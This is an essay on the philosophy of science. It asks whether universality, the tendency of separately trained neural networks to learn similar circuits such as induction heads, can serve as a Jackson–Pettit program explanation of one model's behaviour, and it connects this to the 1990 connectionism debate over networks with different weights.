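# Universality across training runs as program explanation of model behaviour

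## What program explanation is, and what universality claims

Program explanation is a kind of causal explanation that the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described in 1990. It cites a property that ensures that something will be there to produce an effect, but that does not itself produce the effect. Universality is the hypothesis that neural networks, the trained computer models behind present-day AI, develop similar internal machinery when they learn similar tasks in separate training runs. The hypothesis is about many networks, but Jackson and Pettit's account offers one way to make sense of using it to explain what a single network did.

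Suppose somebody trains two language models, A and B, with the same design and on the same text, but from different random starting points. Both read a page where the name "Aldous Quimby" appears near the top and "Aldous" appears again near the bottom, and both correctly predict "Quimby" as the next word. In A, one small component, an *attention head*, finds the earlier "Aldous" and raises the probability of the word that followed it. In B, a head in a different place does this. Researchers call a head with that job an *induction head*. Someone then asks why A wrote "Quimby", and a researcher replies that models like this learn an induction head.

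The pair is made up, but the reply is a natural one. Because it mentions no particular head, it would apply equally well to B, where a different head produced the behaviour. So has the researcher explained what A did, or only said that A is typical?

Jackson and Pettit applied program explanation to the neural networks of their day. Universality in the present sense came later, and interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, describe their findings in other terms, so connecting program explanation to universality is a reconstruction.

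### Efficacy and relevance

The argument comes from *Program Explanation: A General Perspective* (1990) and relies on a distinction between two ways a property can matter to an effect, which most people would treat as the same. A property is causally *efficacious* if the effect occurs at least partly in virtue of something's having that property. When a magnet bends an electron's path, the electron's charge is efficacious, but its distance from Paris is not. Causal *relevance* is broader, and covers any property that a good causal explanation may cite.

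The argument needs three background assumptions. The first is that a causal explanation has to cite a causally relevant property. The fact that a flask left the factory on a Tuesday, for example, does not explain why it cracked. The second is that everyday explanations, and those of biology or economics, often do this by citing temperatures, shapes, beliefs or interest rates. The third is that the properties these explanations cite are not just the properties of physics under other names. A temperature is not the same property as a certain arrangement of molecules with certain velocities, because many arrangements give the same temperature.

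Jackson and Pettit then say when a property is *not* efficacious. A property F fails to be efficacious for an effect if all of the following hold:

1. There is a distinct property G such that F is efficacious for the effect only if G is.
2. The presence of F does not help to produce the presence of G.
3. F does not combine with G to help produce the effect.

The first condition on the list would, on its own, rule out some real causes. In a row of three dominoes, the fall of the first brings down the last only if the fall of the middle one does, so the first condition alone would rule out the first domino's fall as a cause. But that fall is a cause, because it knocked over the middle domino, and the requirement that F does not help to produce G keeps it from being ruled out. Similarly, when two people push a car that neither could move alone, each push is effective only if the other is, yet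 both are causes because they combine. With both kinds of case set aside, what remains is a property whose claim to have produced the effect rests entirely on what another property did.

### The flask and the uranium

A sealed glass flask of water is heated on a burner until the water reaches boiling point and the flask cracks. One explanation is that the water was at that temperature. Another is that a particular molecule struck a particular spot on the glass with enough momentum to break a bond there. (In reality, it takes very many molecules to crack the glass, but the example works just as well with "these molecules" in place of "this one".) Temperature depends on the average energy with which the molecules move, so both explanations concern the same water at the same moment.

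We can apply the test to the temperature, taking G to be the momentum of the molecule that struck the glass. Only molecules hit the glass, so the temperature could have been efficacious in cracking it only if that molecule's momentum was. The temperature did not produce that momentum beforehand, because the moving molecules make up the temperature and the burner is responsible for both. The temperature also did not add a push of its own to the molecule's. It was therefore not efficacious.

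Nearly everyone makes a fourth assumption, that a property is causally relevant only if it is efficacious. Since the temperature of the water is not efficacious in cracking the flask, this assumption makes it causally irrelevant to the cracking. The same reasoning applies to any property that depends on a finer-grained property for its effects, including beliefs, genes and interest rates. Only properties at the most basic level of physics, if there is one, would be causally relevant, and the properties studied by every other science would not be.

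Jackson and Pettit resolve the conflict by giving up the fourth assumption, and the way the temperature mattered gives them an independent reason to do so. Boiling water contains so many fast molecules that one was practically bound to hit some bond hard enough to break it. If the molecule that did so had gone elsewhere, another would have broken a bond instead. The temperature therefore more or less ensured that some molecule would crack the glass, although it did not itself do the cracking.

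They say that the temperature *programs* for the cracking. The comparison is with a computer program, which ensures that certain things happen in the machine although the circuits do all the work of making them happen. A *program explanation* cites a property that programs for the effect, such as the temperature, while a *process explanation* cites the efficacious property that produced it, here the momentum of the molecule. Both are causal explanations, and a property can be causally relevant either by being efficacious or by programming for a property that is.

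The uranium example has the same structure, with an even tighter link between the levels. A piece of uranium gives off radiation over some period. The process explanation lists every atom that decayed in that time. The program explanation is that some of its atoms were decaying. "Having some atoms that decay" is a *higher-order* property, which means that a thing has it by having some other property that meets a stated condition. This piece has it because these particular atoms decayed, and their decay is the property's *realizer* in this case. A different piece, or the same piece on a different day, would have a different realizer.

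The higher-order property, that some atoms decayed, fails the test for efficacy just as the temperature did. It could be efficacious only if the decay of the particular atoms was, but it did not make those atoms decay, and it released no radiation beyond theirs. It still programs for the radiation, and does so with certainty, because if some atoms decay, there must be particular atoms that do. The guarantee in the flask example was only statistical, since it is physically possible, though extremely improbable, for water at boiling point to contain no molecule that hits the glass hard enough. Jackson and Pettit count both examples as program explanations, so the property that a program explanation cites can make an efficacious property very probable without guaranteeing it.

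The same idea applies to a square peg that will not go through a round hole about as wide as the peg's side. The peg stops because particular parts of its corners meet particular parts of the wood around the hole, and neither gives way. The squareness ensures that some part of a corner will be in the way however the carpenter turns the peg, though the squareness itself does not press on anything. Similarly, when someone knocks a fragile glass and it breaks, the molecular structure of the glass causes the break, and the fragility ensures that there is some such structure.

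### How the history might have gone

A process explanation describes how an effect came about, which raises the question of what a program explanation of the same effect adds. It might be only a stopgap until the process can be examined in detail.

Jackson and Pettit answer that the two explanations carry different information. The process explanation of the radiation describes what actually happened, atom by atom, while the program explanation describes what might have happened instead. If other atoms had decayed in place of the ones that did, the uranium would still have given off radiation. Even a complete list of the atoms that decayed does not contain that fact, so someone who had only the list could believe that the uranium would have given off no radiation if those atoms had stayed intact. Someone who knew every collision in the flask could make the same kind of mistake about a single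 molecule.

A clever enough physicist could work out from the full molecular description and the laws of nature what would have happened under other arrangements of the molecules. But to do so she would have to consider those arrangements and notice that they have the same temperature as the actual one, and so she would have reached the program explanation indirectly.

Fragility passes for a program explanation but adds almost nothing. To call a glass fragile is to say that it has some property that makes it break when someone knocks it. Anyone who asks why the glass broke when knocked already knows that it did. They learn only that the breaking was due more to the glass than to some freakish force in the knock, which they could have guessed. The temperature is more informative because people can identify it without mentioning cracks in flasks. A thermometer measures it, and it affects many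 other things, such as how fast sugar dissolves. How informative a program explanation is therefore depends on how much there is to the property it cites apart from the effect. If "induction head" meant only "whatever it is in the model that completes repeated phrases", the researcher's reply about model A would be as uninformative as the one about the glass.

### Invariance and difference-making

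Jackson and Pettit's test for whether a property of this sort is causally relevant is the *invariance of effect under variation of realization*. We hold the higher-order property fixed, vary what realizes it, and see whether the effect still occurs. For example, a man swallows arsenic and dies. He took an exact quantity, made up of particular molecules, and a full account of his death would follow those molecules through his body. But he would still have died if the molecules had been different ones, if the powder had been stirred into soup instead of tea, or if the dose had been a few grains larger. He takes a lethal dose in all these variations, which is why "he took a lethal dose of arsenic" explains the death.

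In a subtler example, someone dies because the aluminium ladder they are carrying touches a power line. Aluminium conducts electricity because a cloud of electrons can move freely through the metal. The same cloud also makes the metal opaque, shiny and a good conductor of heat, so all four properties have the same realizer. Yet it would be absurd to say that the person died because the ladder was opaque.

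Conductivity and opacity differ in what happens when the realizer changes. A soaking wet wooden ladder conducts electricity through salts dissolved in the water, so touching the line with it can also kill. Conductivity therefore stays tied to the death under a different realizer, but opacity does not, since fibreglass ladders are opaque too and electricians buy them for safety. A property is relevant only if other realizers of it, besides the one present on this occasion, could also produce the effect.

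*The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem* (Pettit 2017) turned the test into a definition. A higher-level property programs for an effect if its actual realizer, at any lower level, gives rise to a realizer of the effect, and any other possible realizer at that level would have done so too. The definition allows both the property and the effect to have many possible realizers. A death can occur in many ways, which may differ only in the second at which the heart stops, and the lethal dose programs for a death without settling which one occurs. Similarly, a model that writes "Quimby" might have given the word a probability of 0.91 or 0.94, and it would have completed the name in either case.

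Taken literally, "any possible realizer" is too strict a standard for the flask example, because some very unusual arrangements of molecules have the right temperature but don't break the glass. The flask meets a looser standard, under which the property only has to make it very probable that its realizer produces the effect. Training a network involves chance at several points, so a claim about what networks learn can probably meet only this looser standard.

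Pettit also defines a stricter relation than programming. A property *makes a difference* to an effect, or is a "super-programmer" for it, if its presence programs for the effect and its absence programs for the effect's not happening. In the arsenic example, suppose that 200 milligrams would be enough to kill the man and he swallowed 412. Having swallowed exactly 412 milligrams programs for his death, because any 412 milligrams would have killed him, but it does not make a difference to his death, because 411 would have killed him too. Having swallowed at least 200 milligrams does make a difference, provided that nothing else was about to kill him. If a second poisoner had stood ready with cyanide, even the lethal dose of arsenic would not have made a difference, although it would still have programmed for the death.

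For model A, programming requires that any induction head, wherever it sat in the network, would have led the model to write "Quimby", while difference-making requires that the model would not have written it without one. A model might meet the first condition but not the second if it had a backup way of finishing the name. Philosophers also dispute whether programming is enough for causal relevance.

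### Networks, seeds and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It takes in a list of numbers, which may stand for a picture or a stretch of text, multiplies and adds them in successive stages called *layers*, with some simple non-linear steps in between, and puts out another list. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. During training, a procedure feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output (the *loss*), and changes each weight slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this many times. Nobody writes the finished weights by hand, so researchers have to study a trained network to find out how it works.

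A *training run* is one complete training of a network. Its *seed*, the number from which the computer generates random numbers, fixes the run's random choices, which are the starting weights and often also the order of the examples. Repeating the run with the same set-up and seed should give the same network, apart from small differences caused by the hardware. Changing only the seed gives a network with different weights, which may behave almost identically. Researchers therefore train the same design on the same data under several seeds, as was done for A and B, and compare the results to find out which facts about a network are accidents of one run.

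Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer adds to the numbers in these lists. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for each possible next token.

*Attention heads* are the parts of a layer that move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. For the current token, a head computes how much attention to give to each available position. Write these amounts as a₁, a₂, …, aₙ; none is negative and together they add up to 1. Write v₁, v₂, …, vₙ for what the head extracts from the list of numbers at each position. The head then contributes

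a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

to the list for the current token. If a₇ is close to 1, the head is in effect copying something from the seventh token. An induction head, at the second "Aldous", has its large value at the "Quimby" that followed the first. Each layer has several heads side by side, and a large model may have thousands in all. The design of the model gives every one of them the same form. What each head attends to and what it extracts depend on its weights, so training decides which head, if any, becomes an induction head.

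Heads and other components do little in isolation, so researchers usually look for a *circuit*, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define circuits as sub-graphs of the network that consist of features and the weights connecting them. They mainly define a *feature* as a unit of what the network represents that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. In an image model, it might be a curve at a certain angle. Their review also contains a different definition, and Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) remark in *A Toy Model of Universality* that a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to give. The lack of a settled definition matters for universality because whether two networks have the same features depends on what counts as a feature.

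Researchers test whether a component does what they think it does by interfering with it. *Ablation* means removing a component, or replacing its output with something uninformative such as zeros or an average, and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. Chughtai and colleagues did this on small networks. Ablating the parts they had used to explain a network's behaviour destroyed its performance, while ablating the parts they took to be noise left performance unchanged or improved it. Seeing only that a head is active while the model writes "Quimby" is much weaker evidence, since the head could be doing something else.

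Neuroscientists study brains using the same reasoning that underlies ablation in AI. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a mechanistic explanation identifies a mechanism's parts, their causal interactions and their organisation, and scientists learn what each part contributes by altering the parts piecemeal.

*Mechanistic interpretability*, the branch of AI research that looks for circuits, has taken over this ideal. Bereska and Gavves describe its aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field partly by its search for causal-mechanistic explanations, which it characterises as following the causal process from end to end. This is close to what Jackson and Pettit call process explanation, but not quite the same.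 A head is itself fairly abstract, realized by electrical events in a chip, so a strict reader of their test could deny that heads are efficacious at all. But relative to a claim about what models in general learn, the head in A with its particular weights plays the same role as the molecule that hit the glass.

### Strong and weak universality

Chughtai and colleagues trace the universality hypothesis to Li and colleagues in 2016 and Olah and colleagues in 2020. In its general form, the hypothesis is that different models learn similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. If it is true, what researchers learn by taking apart a small network should carry over to the large ones people use. If it is false, they may still learn some general principles from small networks, but Chughtai and colleagues think the field should then focus on more automated methods that work directly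 on large models.

"Similar" could mean many things, so the same researchers divide the hypothesis into two. *Strong universality* is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. *Weak universality* is the claim that there are underlying principles to discover, but any given model implements them in features and circuits that are somewhat arbitrary.

Bereska and Gavves state both versions with slightly different emphasis. Their strong version says that models trained on similar tasks, with similar data and techniques, develop the same *core* features and circuits, so the models may still differ in other features and circuits. Their weak version says that models *generally* converge on analogous solutions that follow common principles, but that the features and circuits implementing these solutions can vary with the random seed, architecture and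 other training settings. Because of the word "generally", an occasional exception would not refute weak universality.

A transformer adds together the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so swapping two heads in the same layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the model computes. Strong universality is therefore compatible with A's induction head being the third in layer five and B's being the seventh. If B's induction head is in layer nine instead, or if two heads in B together do what A's one head does, it is debatable whether A and B have the same circuit, and the answer depends on how finely we sort circuits into types. If B completed the name without an induction head, strong universality would be false of A and B.

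Weak universality could still be true of the two models in that last case, if one principle covered both methods. How informative it would be depends on what the principle rules out. "Each model has some means of carrying a name forward from earlier in the text" rules out some models, such as one that memorised every full name in its training data and ignored the earlier text. "Each model has some way of reducing the loss" rules out nothing that training could have produced, and would explain "Quimby" even less well than the fragility of the glass explains its breaking.

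## From a pattern across training runs to an explanation of one model

"Models like this learn an induction head" is a claim about a population of models, and it cannot by itself explain why one of them, A, wrote "Quimby". Nearly every house in a street may have a gas boiler, but the radiators at number 14 are hot because of whatever heating system number 14 has. To turn the researcher's reply into an explanation of A, we have to add that A has an induction head and used it on the page about Aldous Quimby.

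In practice, researchers more often know about one model than about the population of models that different training runs produce. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that most circuit analysis studies a single model. When someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, we usually don't know whether a model of the same design trained from a different seed also has it.

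A circuit that occurs in only one model can still explain that model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns against treating circuits from a model trained on data about a disease as an account of the disease, unless they also appear when the model is retrained from other starting points. That is sensible advice about learning medicine from models, but a circuit that no other model shares may fully explain why this model flagged this patient. A process explanation therefore doesn't need recurrence. Recurrence can contribute to a program explanation only if some property of A itself programs for what A did.

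### What could the property be?

One candidate is the training recipe, meaning the design, the data, the loss and the procedure that adjusts the weights. A and B share it, and it makes an induction head very likely. But it does this by helping to produce one, so it is an ordinary earlier cause, like the first domino in the row, and does not program for the behaviour as the temperature of the water does. If an engineer typed A's finished weights into a computer from a printout, the resulting model would write "Quimby" just as A does, although nobody had trained it. The recipe affects what A does now only through the weights it produced.

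The recipe does explain why a model developed a behaviour. Biderman and colleagues distinguish this from why the model did something on a given input, and they think a science of AI should address development first. An account of the training process applies to every model that the process produces. But a question about development can still concern either the population of models or one individual model. To find which training examples are responsible for a behaviour, researchers can ask what would happen if they reshuffled the data and retrained, or they can hold the actual run fixed and ask what each example contributed to this model. The answers can differ because later examples influence a model more, and Biderman and colleagues complain that published work often confuses the two questions.

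We might instead cite A's capacity to complete repeated names. A at least has this property when it writes "Quimby", but the property is about as uninformative as the fragility of the glass, and shows little more than that the answer wasn't a lucky guess. A broader capacity would be more informative. If A can also complete repeated strings of random tokens, it isn't relying on names it memorised.

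But even perfect performance on a task doesn't show which mechanism a network uses. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied thirty small networks that read a string of zeros and ones and reported whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All thirty were always right. The researchers then copied the values of some of a network's six hidden units from its run on one string into its run on another, and checked whether its answer changed to match. In ten networks, copying two units changed the answer to match more than 90% of the time. Nineteen networks needed three units to reach that rate, and one needed four.

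### Containing some circuit that carries out a computation

The most promising candidate is "containing some circuit that carries out computation C", which has the same form as "having some atoms that decay". Models A and B have this property because of different heads. In each model, the particular head alone causes the word, so the property is not efficacious, but it may still program for the word.

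How much it explains depends on C. If C is just "turn a text with a repeated name into the right next word", then saying that the model contains a circuit for C only restates that the model has the capacity. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the vision scientist David Marr's 1982 distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. C needs to be an algorithm, such as the induction head's method of finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. A researcher can check where a head attends without having the model complete a name, so we can identify this C separately from the effect, as we can a temperature.

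A model can also contain a circuit without using it on a given page. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes findings that different prompt templates for the same task lead to systematically different circuits. To ensure anything about "Quimby", the property should therefore be "containing some circuit that carries out C on pages like this one".

He and colleagues tested precise claims of nearly this kind in language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The researchers took pairs of prompts with different answers and ran the model on one prompt, replacing the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last token with those heads' outputs from the other prompt. The swap succeeded if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer. "Some set of at most k heads succeeds more than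 90% of the time" is a claim about a single model, and finding one such set establishes it. To show that a set was the smallest possible, the researchers had to rule out every smaller one. In seven other language models, this took about a thousand interventions for all the single heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 for all the pairs.

By this measure GPT-2 Small needs three heads, while five other models with the same design, differing from one another only in their seeds, need two each. All six get at least 98.9% of the answers right. In all six, a set of at most three heads carries the answer, but if we lower the limit to two heads, this is true of only five. Whether the models share the property thus depends partly on how loosely we define it. Neither version of the property describes an algorithm, because it identifies which heads carry the answer but not how the model worked it out.

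### The structure of the task

The mathematics of a task doesn't alone explain a network's answers the way geometry explained the square peg's behaviour, because the mathematical structure may belong only to the task, whereas squareness belongs to the peg. Suppose a network learns to add hours on a clock, so that 9 plus 5 gives 2. The hours form a cycle however the network adds them. A network that memorised all 144 sums would do the same arithmetic without using the cycle.

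A property of the network, such as representing the hours as points around a circle, could program for the answers. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) looks for shared properties of this kind in networks trained on clock-style addition. It reports extensive evidence that their representations have a common geometry, although earlier work had claimed that such networks learn entirely separate circuits. Once we locate the structure inside the network, we are again appealing to the property of "containing some circuit that carries out C". The mathematics then helps to specify C and explains why C gives the right answers.

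A similar correction applies to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which proposes that two seeds have learned the same features if some rotation lines up their feature directions (the directions in the space of a model's internal numbers that each correspond to one feature). The existence of such a rotation is a relation between two models, and A would have written "Quimby" even if nobody had trained B. But rotations preserve the angles between feature directions, and the angles between A's feature directions are a property of A alone, so they could be a candidate explanation. The explanation would have to involve many features, because some rotation will turn any single direction into any other.

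### Forty-eight runs out of fifty

Suppose a team trains a model 50 times, changing only the seed, and every run learns to complete repeated names. The team examines the internals of all 50 models and finds that 48 use an induction head to do this, while the other two use some other method. A 51st run then produces a model that correctly completes the repeated name "Quimby", but nobody has looked inside it yet.

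The team can be fairly confident of finding an induction head, since 48 of the 50 runs (96%) produced one. Laplace's rule of succession, which initially treats every underlying frequency as equally likely, gives (48 + 1)/(50 + 2), or about 94%. With only 50 runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying frequency extends from about 86% to over 99%.

The count could also be wrong, because methods for finding circuits involve random choices of their own. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one such method can return very different circuits when researchers repeat it on the same data. The paper's own method is much more consistent. Across 40 repetitions for each of 100 image classes, two circuits for the same class shared an average of 97% of the components found in either. With a less reliable method, one of the team's two exceptions might have an induction head that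 the search missed.

The 94% is a degree of confidence about run 51, which either has an induction head or lacks one. If it has one that was at work, that head is why it wrote "Quimby", and run 51 would write the same word even if the team deleted the other 48 models. If run 51 lacks an induction head, the proposed explanation is false, however common induction heads are in other models.

Still, Jackson and Pettit say that we can offer a program explanation without knowing what the realizer is, as long as we have grounds for believing that there is one. For example, we can explain why the flask cracked without identifying the molecule that cracked it. So the 48 runs give the team grounds for saying, before anyone looks inside the model from run 51, that it wrote "Quimby" because it has an induction head, though there is roughly a one in seventeen chance that it has no such head.

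The 96% and the probability in the flask example are probabilities of different things. In the flask example, water at boiling point will very probably crack the glass. The 48 out of 50 is more like finding that 48 out of 50 flasks left on a burner reached boiling point. We would still need to know whether boiling water cracks flasks. Similarly, how often training produces an induction head is a separate question from whether having one leads a model to write "Quimby".

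A structure can even recur across training runs without helping the models perform. Biderman and colleagues cite neurons that respond to only one class of output. These neurons looked like a promising way to interpret networks until researchers found that they make performance worse. Later work traced them to an early stage of training. A leftover like this could appear in all 50 of 50 runs without explaining why any of the models succeed.

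### Changing the seed is not changing the realizer

Once somebody has found the induction head in run 51, the team no longer needs the other runs as evidence that the head exists. Those runs might still show that a different head would have done just as well, which is the extra information a program explanation is supposed to give. The other 48 models contain 48 different induction heads, and all of them complete names.

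But Jackson and Pettit's test holds the property fixed and varies only its realizer. Changing the seed can remove the property, as it did in two of the 50 runs. It also changes nearly every weight in the network, including those in the parts that feed the head and the parts that use its output. If a model with an induction head failed to complete a name, a later layer might have overridden the head. If all such models succeeded, that may be because each head developed alongside the rest of its own network, and none of them would have worked in the network from run 51.

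A better test would use only run 51. The team could remove its induction head, freeze all the other weights, train a new head to carry out the same computation, and see whether the model still wrote "Quimby". Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers who study something across seeds implicitly treat the details of each seed as noise. That is reasonable when asking what models generally learn. But in run 51 those details include the rest of the network, which has to be held constant to test what would have happened with a different head.

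There is a further problem if the comparison includes only successful runs. Suppose the team had actually started 60 runs and set aside ten that never learned to complete names. The remaining 50 tell us how often a successful model has an induction head. Programming requires the reverse, that a model with an induction head will succeed. If x of the ten failures also have an induction head, the proportion of models with one that succeed is

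48 / (48 + x)

This is 100% if x is 0 and about 83% if x is 10, and the 50 successful runs look the same in both cases. They support the conclusion that a run that has learned to complete names very probably has an induction head. The team can therefore infer that run 51 has one, but not that having one is enough to complete names.

### Something has to do the work in each model

A program explanation leaves out the particular component that produced the behaviour, but it still requires that there was one. A pattern across models therefore can't explain what A did if nothing in A corresponds to it. The temperature programs for the cracking only because there are molecules in that flask to do it. Likewise, "containing an induction head" can explain what B wrote only if something in B was efficacious. That component need not be the same as the one in A, so strong universality can be false of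 A and B even though the same program explanation applies to both.

This requirement brings back the worry that a head is too abstract to be efficacious. Jackson and Pettit remark, citing their essay *Structural explanation in social theory* (1992), that we can draw the line between program and process relative to a chosen level. At the level of heads and circuits, what A's head does is the process, and "containing an induction head" programs for the result. If we go down to the chip, the head becomes the program. It ensures that some pattern of voltages will raise the probability of "Quimby", though the pattern would be different on another chip.

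Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take a similar view of mechanisms in general. A neuron's firing can count as a simple activity at one level and be explained at a lower level by the opening and closing of ion channels. They argue that no level is the only truly mechanistic one, and that the best way to divide up a network depends on what researchers want to know. This lets us treat heads as efficacious without settling what is efficacious in fundamental physics. But anyone who offers a program explanation of a model should say which level they count as the process.

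The right level of description also depends on whether the question is about one model or many. Biderman and colleagues say that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is the wrong level, because which neurons take part changes a lot during training and between models of different sizes. That is a good reason to leave neuron 347 out of a theory of language models, but it may well be part of how one finished model produced a particular answer.

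### Four questions for each case

We can ask the same four questions about each of the cases that follow:

1. **What is the property?** It has to belong to the individual model, and we should be able to identify it without mentioning the behaviour that it is supposed to explain.
2. **Does it ensure a realizer?** If the property is "containing some circuit that carries out C", it does so by definition, and the difficulty lies in showing that the model has the property. If the property is that the model represents hours around a circle, we also need evidence that some component uses the circle.
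3. **Would other realizers have given the same effect?** Comparing seeds gives some evidence about this, but replacing the realizer inside one model would give better evidence.
4. **Does the behaviour go when the property goes?** Ablating one head may not tell us, because a model with two induction heads still contains one after it loses the other. If the behaviour survives the loss of the property itself, the property does not make a difference in Pettit's sense, though it may still program.

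## The 1990 debate over connectionist networks with different weights

Philosophers were already debating in 1990 whether the same explanation can apply to networks with different weights. The debate was about *connectionism*, the approach in cognitive science that models thinking with neural networks, and it concerned beliefs rather than circuits. Philosophers asked whether "it believes that dogs have fur" can explain what either of two networks does when they store the same information in quite different weights.

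Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that the everyday account of beliefs and desires cannot be right if the mind is a connectionist network of a certain kind. In everyday psychology, they say, a belief or desire is a separate state with its own meaning, which can cause behaviour on one occasion and play no part on another. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant, and goes to her office believing she can do either there. On the everyday view, she may have gone only because she wanted to talk to the assistant, even if wanting to send e-mail would have been enough by itself.

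Ramsey and colleagues consider networks that spread each piece of information over many weights, and in which no single hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) stands for anything in particular. They treat these networks as rival theories of how memory works, not as descriptions of how the brain implements some more familiar theory. They conclude that if such networks turn out to be the best account of human memory, then beliefs do not exist, just as phlogiston does not. They take no position on whether the networks are the best account.

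### Network A and Network B

To illustrate the problem, Ramsey and colleagues built Network A, which had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If each unit feeds every unit in the next layer, as is usual, the network has 68 weights. An adjustable constant for each of the five hidden and output units brings the total to 73 numbers set by training. Each input was a string of 16 zeros and ones, with the first eight representing an animal and the last eight an attribute, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas", until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

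Network A generalised beyond the list it was trained on. It output yes for "Cats have legs" and no for "Cats have scales", though neither sentence was on the list.

The researchers then trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". An older kind of model stores each proposition as a separate node with labelled links, so this fact could be added without changing anything else. But B's weights differed from A's in many places, and no part of B stored the fact about eggs. Both networks classify "Dogs have fur" as true, as would any number of others trained on slightly more or fewer propositions. Yet Ramsey and colleagues hold that these networks share no feature that a connectionist could state in a scientific law. They call the class "a chaotically disjunctive set".

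Networks A and B differ in what they learned, whereas universality usually concerns networks trained on the same data with different seeds. The argument still applies, because changing the seed also changes nearly every weight. If the argument is sound, "networks like this store the information that dogs have fur" might be true of every run without identifying anything inside any of the networks that explains its output.

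The weakest step in Ramsey and colleagues' argument is the inference from many scattered differences to no common feature. Two networks can differ in all 73 numbers and still share a property that depends on those numbers together, just as two flasks of gas can have the same temperature even if no molecule in one moves like any molecule in the other. Ramsey and colleagues concede that their networks might contain a hidden system that codes each proposition separately, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they think it is up to the critic to show that this is likely. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* objects more generally that connectionism's failure to vindicate everyday psychology would not show everyday psychology to be false, any more than quantum physics shows that there are no tables.

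### Jill, the library and the umbrella

Jackson and Pettit reply that a belief can be causally relevant without having a state to itself, so their reply does not depend on finding a hidden code. Their example involves Jill, a library and an umbrella, and can be filled in as follows. Jill walks to the library to borrow a book. She believes that the library is open and that her umbrella is in the hall cupboard, and a single distributed state of her brain realizes both beliefs. That state causes her to go to the library, so in one sense the two beliefs have an equal claim to be the cause.

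Only her belief that the library is open programs for her walk. The invariance test separates it from her belief about the umbrella, as it separated the ladder's conductivity from its opacity. If we hold the belief about the library fixed and let another brain state realize it, she still goes, whether or not the new state also carries information about the umbrella. If we hold the belief about the umbrella fixed instead, some of the states that could realize it come without the belief about the library, and in those cases she stays at home.

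This deals with the complaint that a distributed network has no separate part for each belief, but it leaves open what the network states that realize the same belief have in common. They need not look alike. But suppose "Network A stores the information that dogs have fur" means only that A's output is above 0.9 when it receives the code for "Dogs have fur". Then storing the information explains that output no better than fragility explains why a glass broke.

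The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a simpler test, which also does not require separate parts. As Stich describes it in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief helped cause an action if the agent would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur.

Stich objects with a story about Inspector Clouseau. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Perhaps only the belief about the train led him to this conclusion. But without that belief, he might have reached the same conclusion from his belief about the hotel. Clark's test would then wrongly rule out the belief about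 the train.

The program account avoids this mistake, since a property can program for an effect even when there is a backup cause, as in the case of the arsenic and the second poisoner. But it has a different problem if one distributed state realizes both of Clouseau's beliefs. That state led to his conclusion, and any other state that realized either belief would have done the same, at least in a mind otherwise like his. Both beliefs therefore program for the conclusion, and on this account nothing makes it true that he relied on his belief about the train and not the one about the hotel.

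Ramsey and colleagues had made the same point against a suggestion they credit to Ned Block and Jackson, that a belief is a network's disposition to produce a certain pattern of activation. Such dispositions last, as beliefs do, but Ramsey and colleagues see no way to say that one of them took part in an inference while another did not. Jackson and Pettit can explain why the umbrella is irrelevant to Jill's walk, but they would need to find more structure inside Clouseau to explain which of two beliefs he used when either would have been enough. A language model that could complete a name by either of two methods, using overlapping components, would raise the same difficulty.

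### Clark's equivalence classes

If the networks that store a given fact have something in common, it might be the general form of their method. Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, discusses *competence models*, which describe the abstract structure of a solution to a problem. The description can include much more than which answers are correct, but it leaves the exact procedure open. He writes that the purpose of these models is to specify "some equivalence class of algorithms/processing strategies", a set whose members count as the same in psychology because of the properties they share.

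For example, one person may add 47 and 38 by starting with the units, while another adds 40 and 30 first and then 7 and 8. They follow different procedures, but both split the numbers into tens and units, and a single competence model can cover both.

Clark's abstract doesn't mention program explanation, but the two ideas fit together. "Using some algorithm from this class" is a higher-order property, and whichever algorithm a network uses is its realizer. This property is a looser version of "containing some circuit that carries out computation C", and could be true of networks that weak universality covers but strong universality does not.

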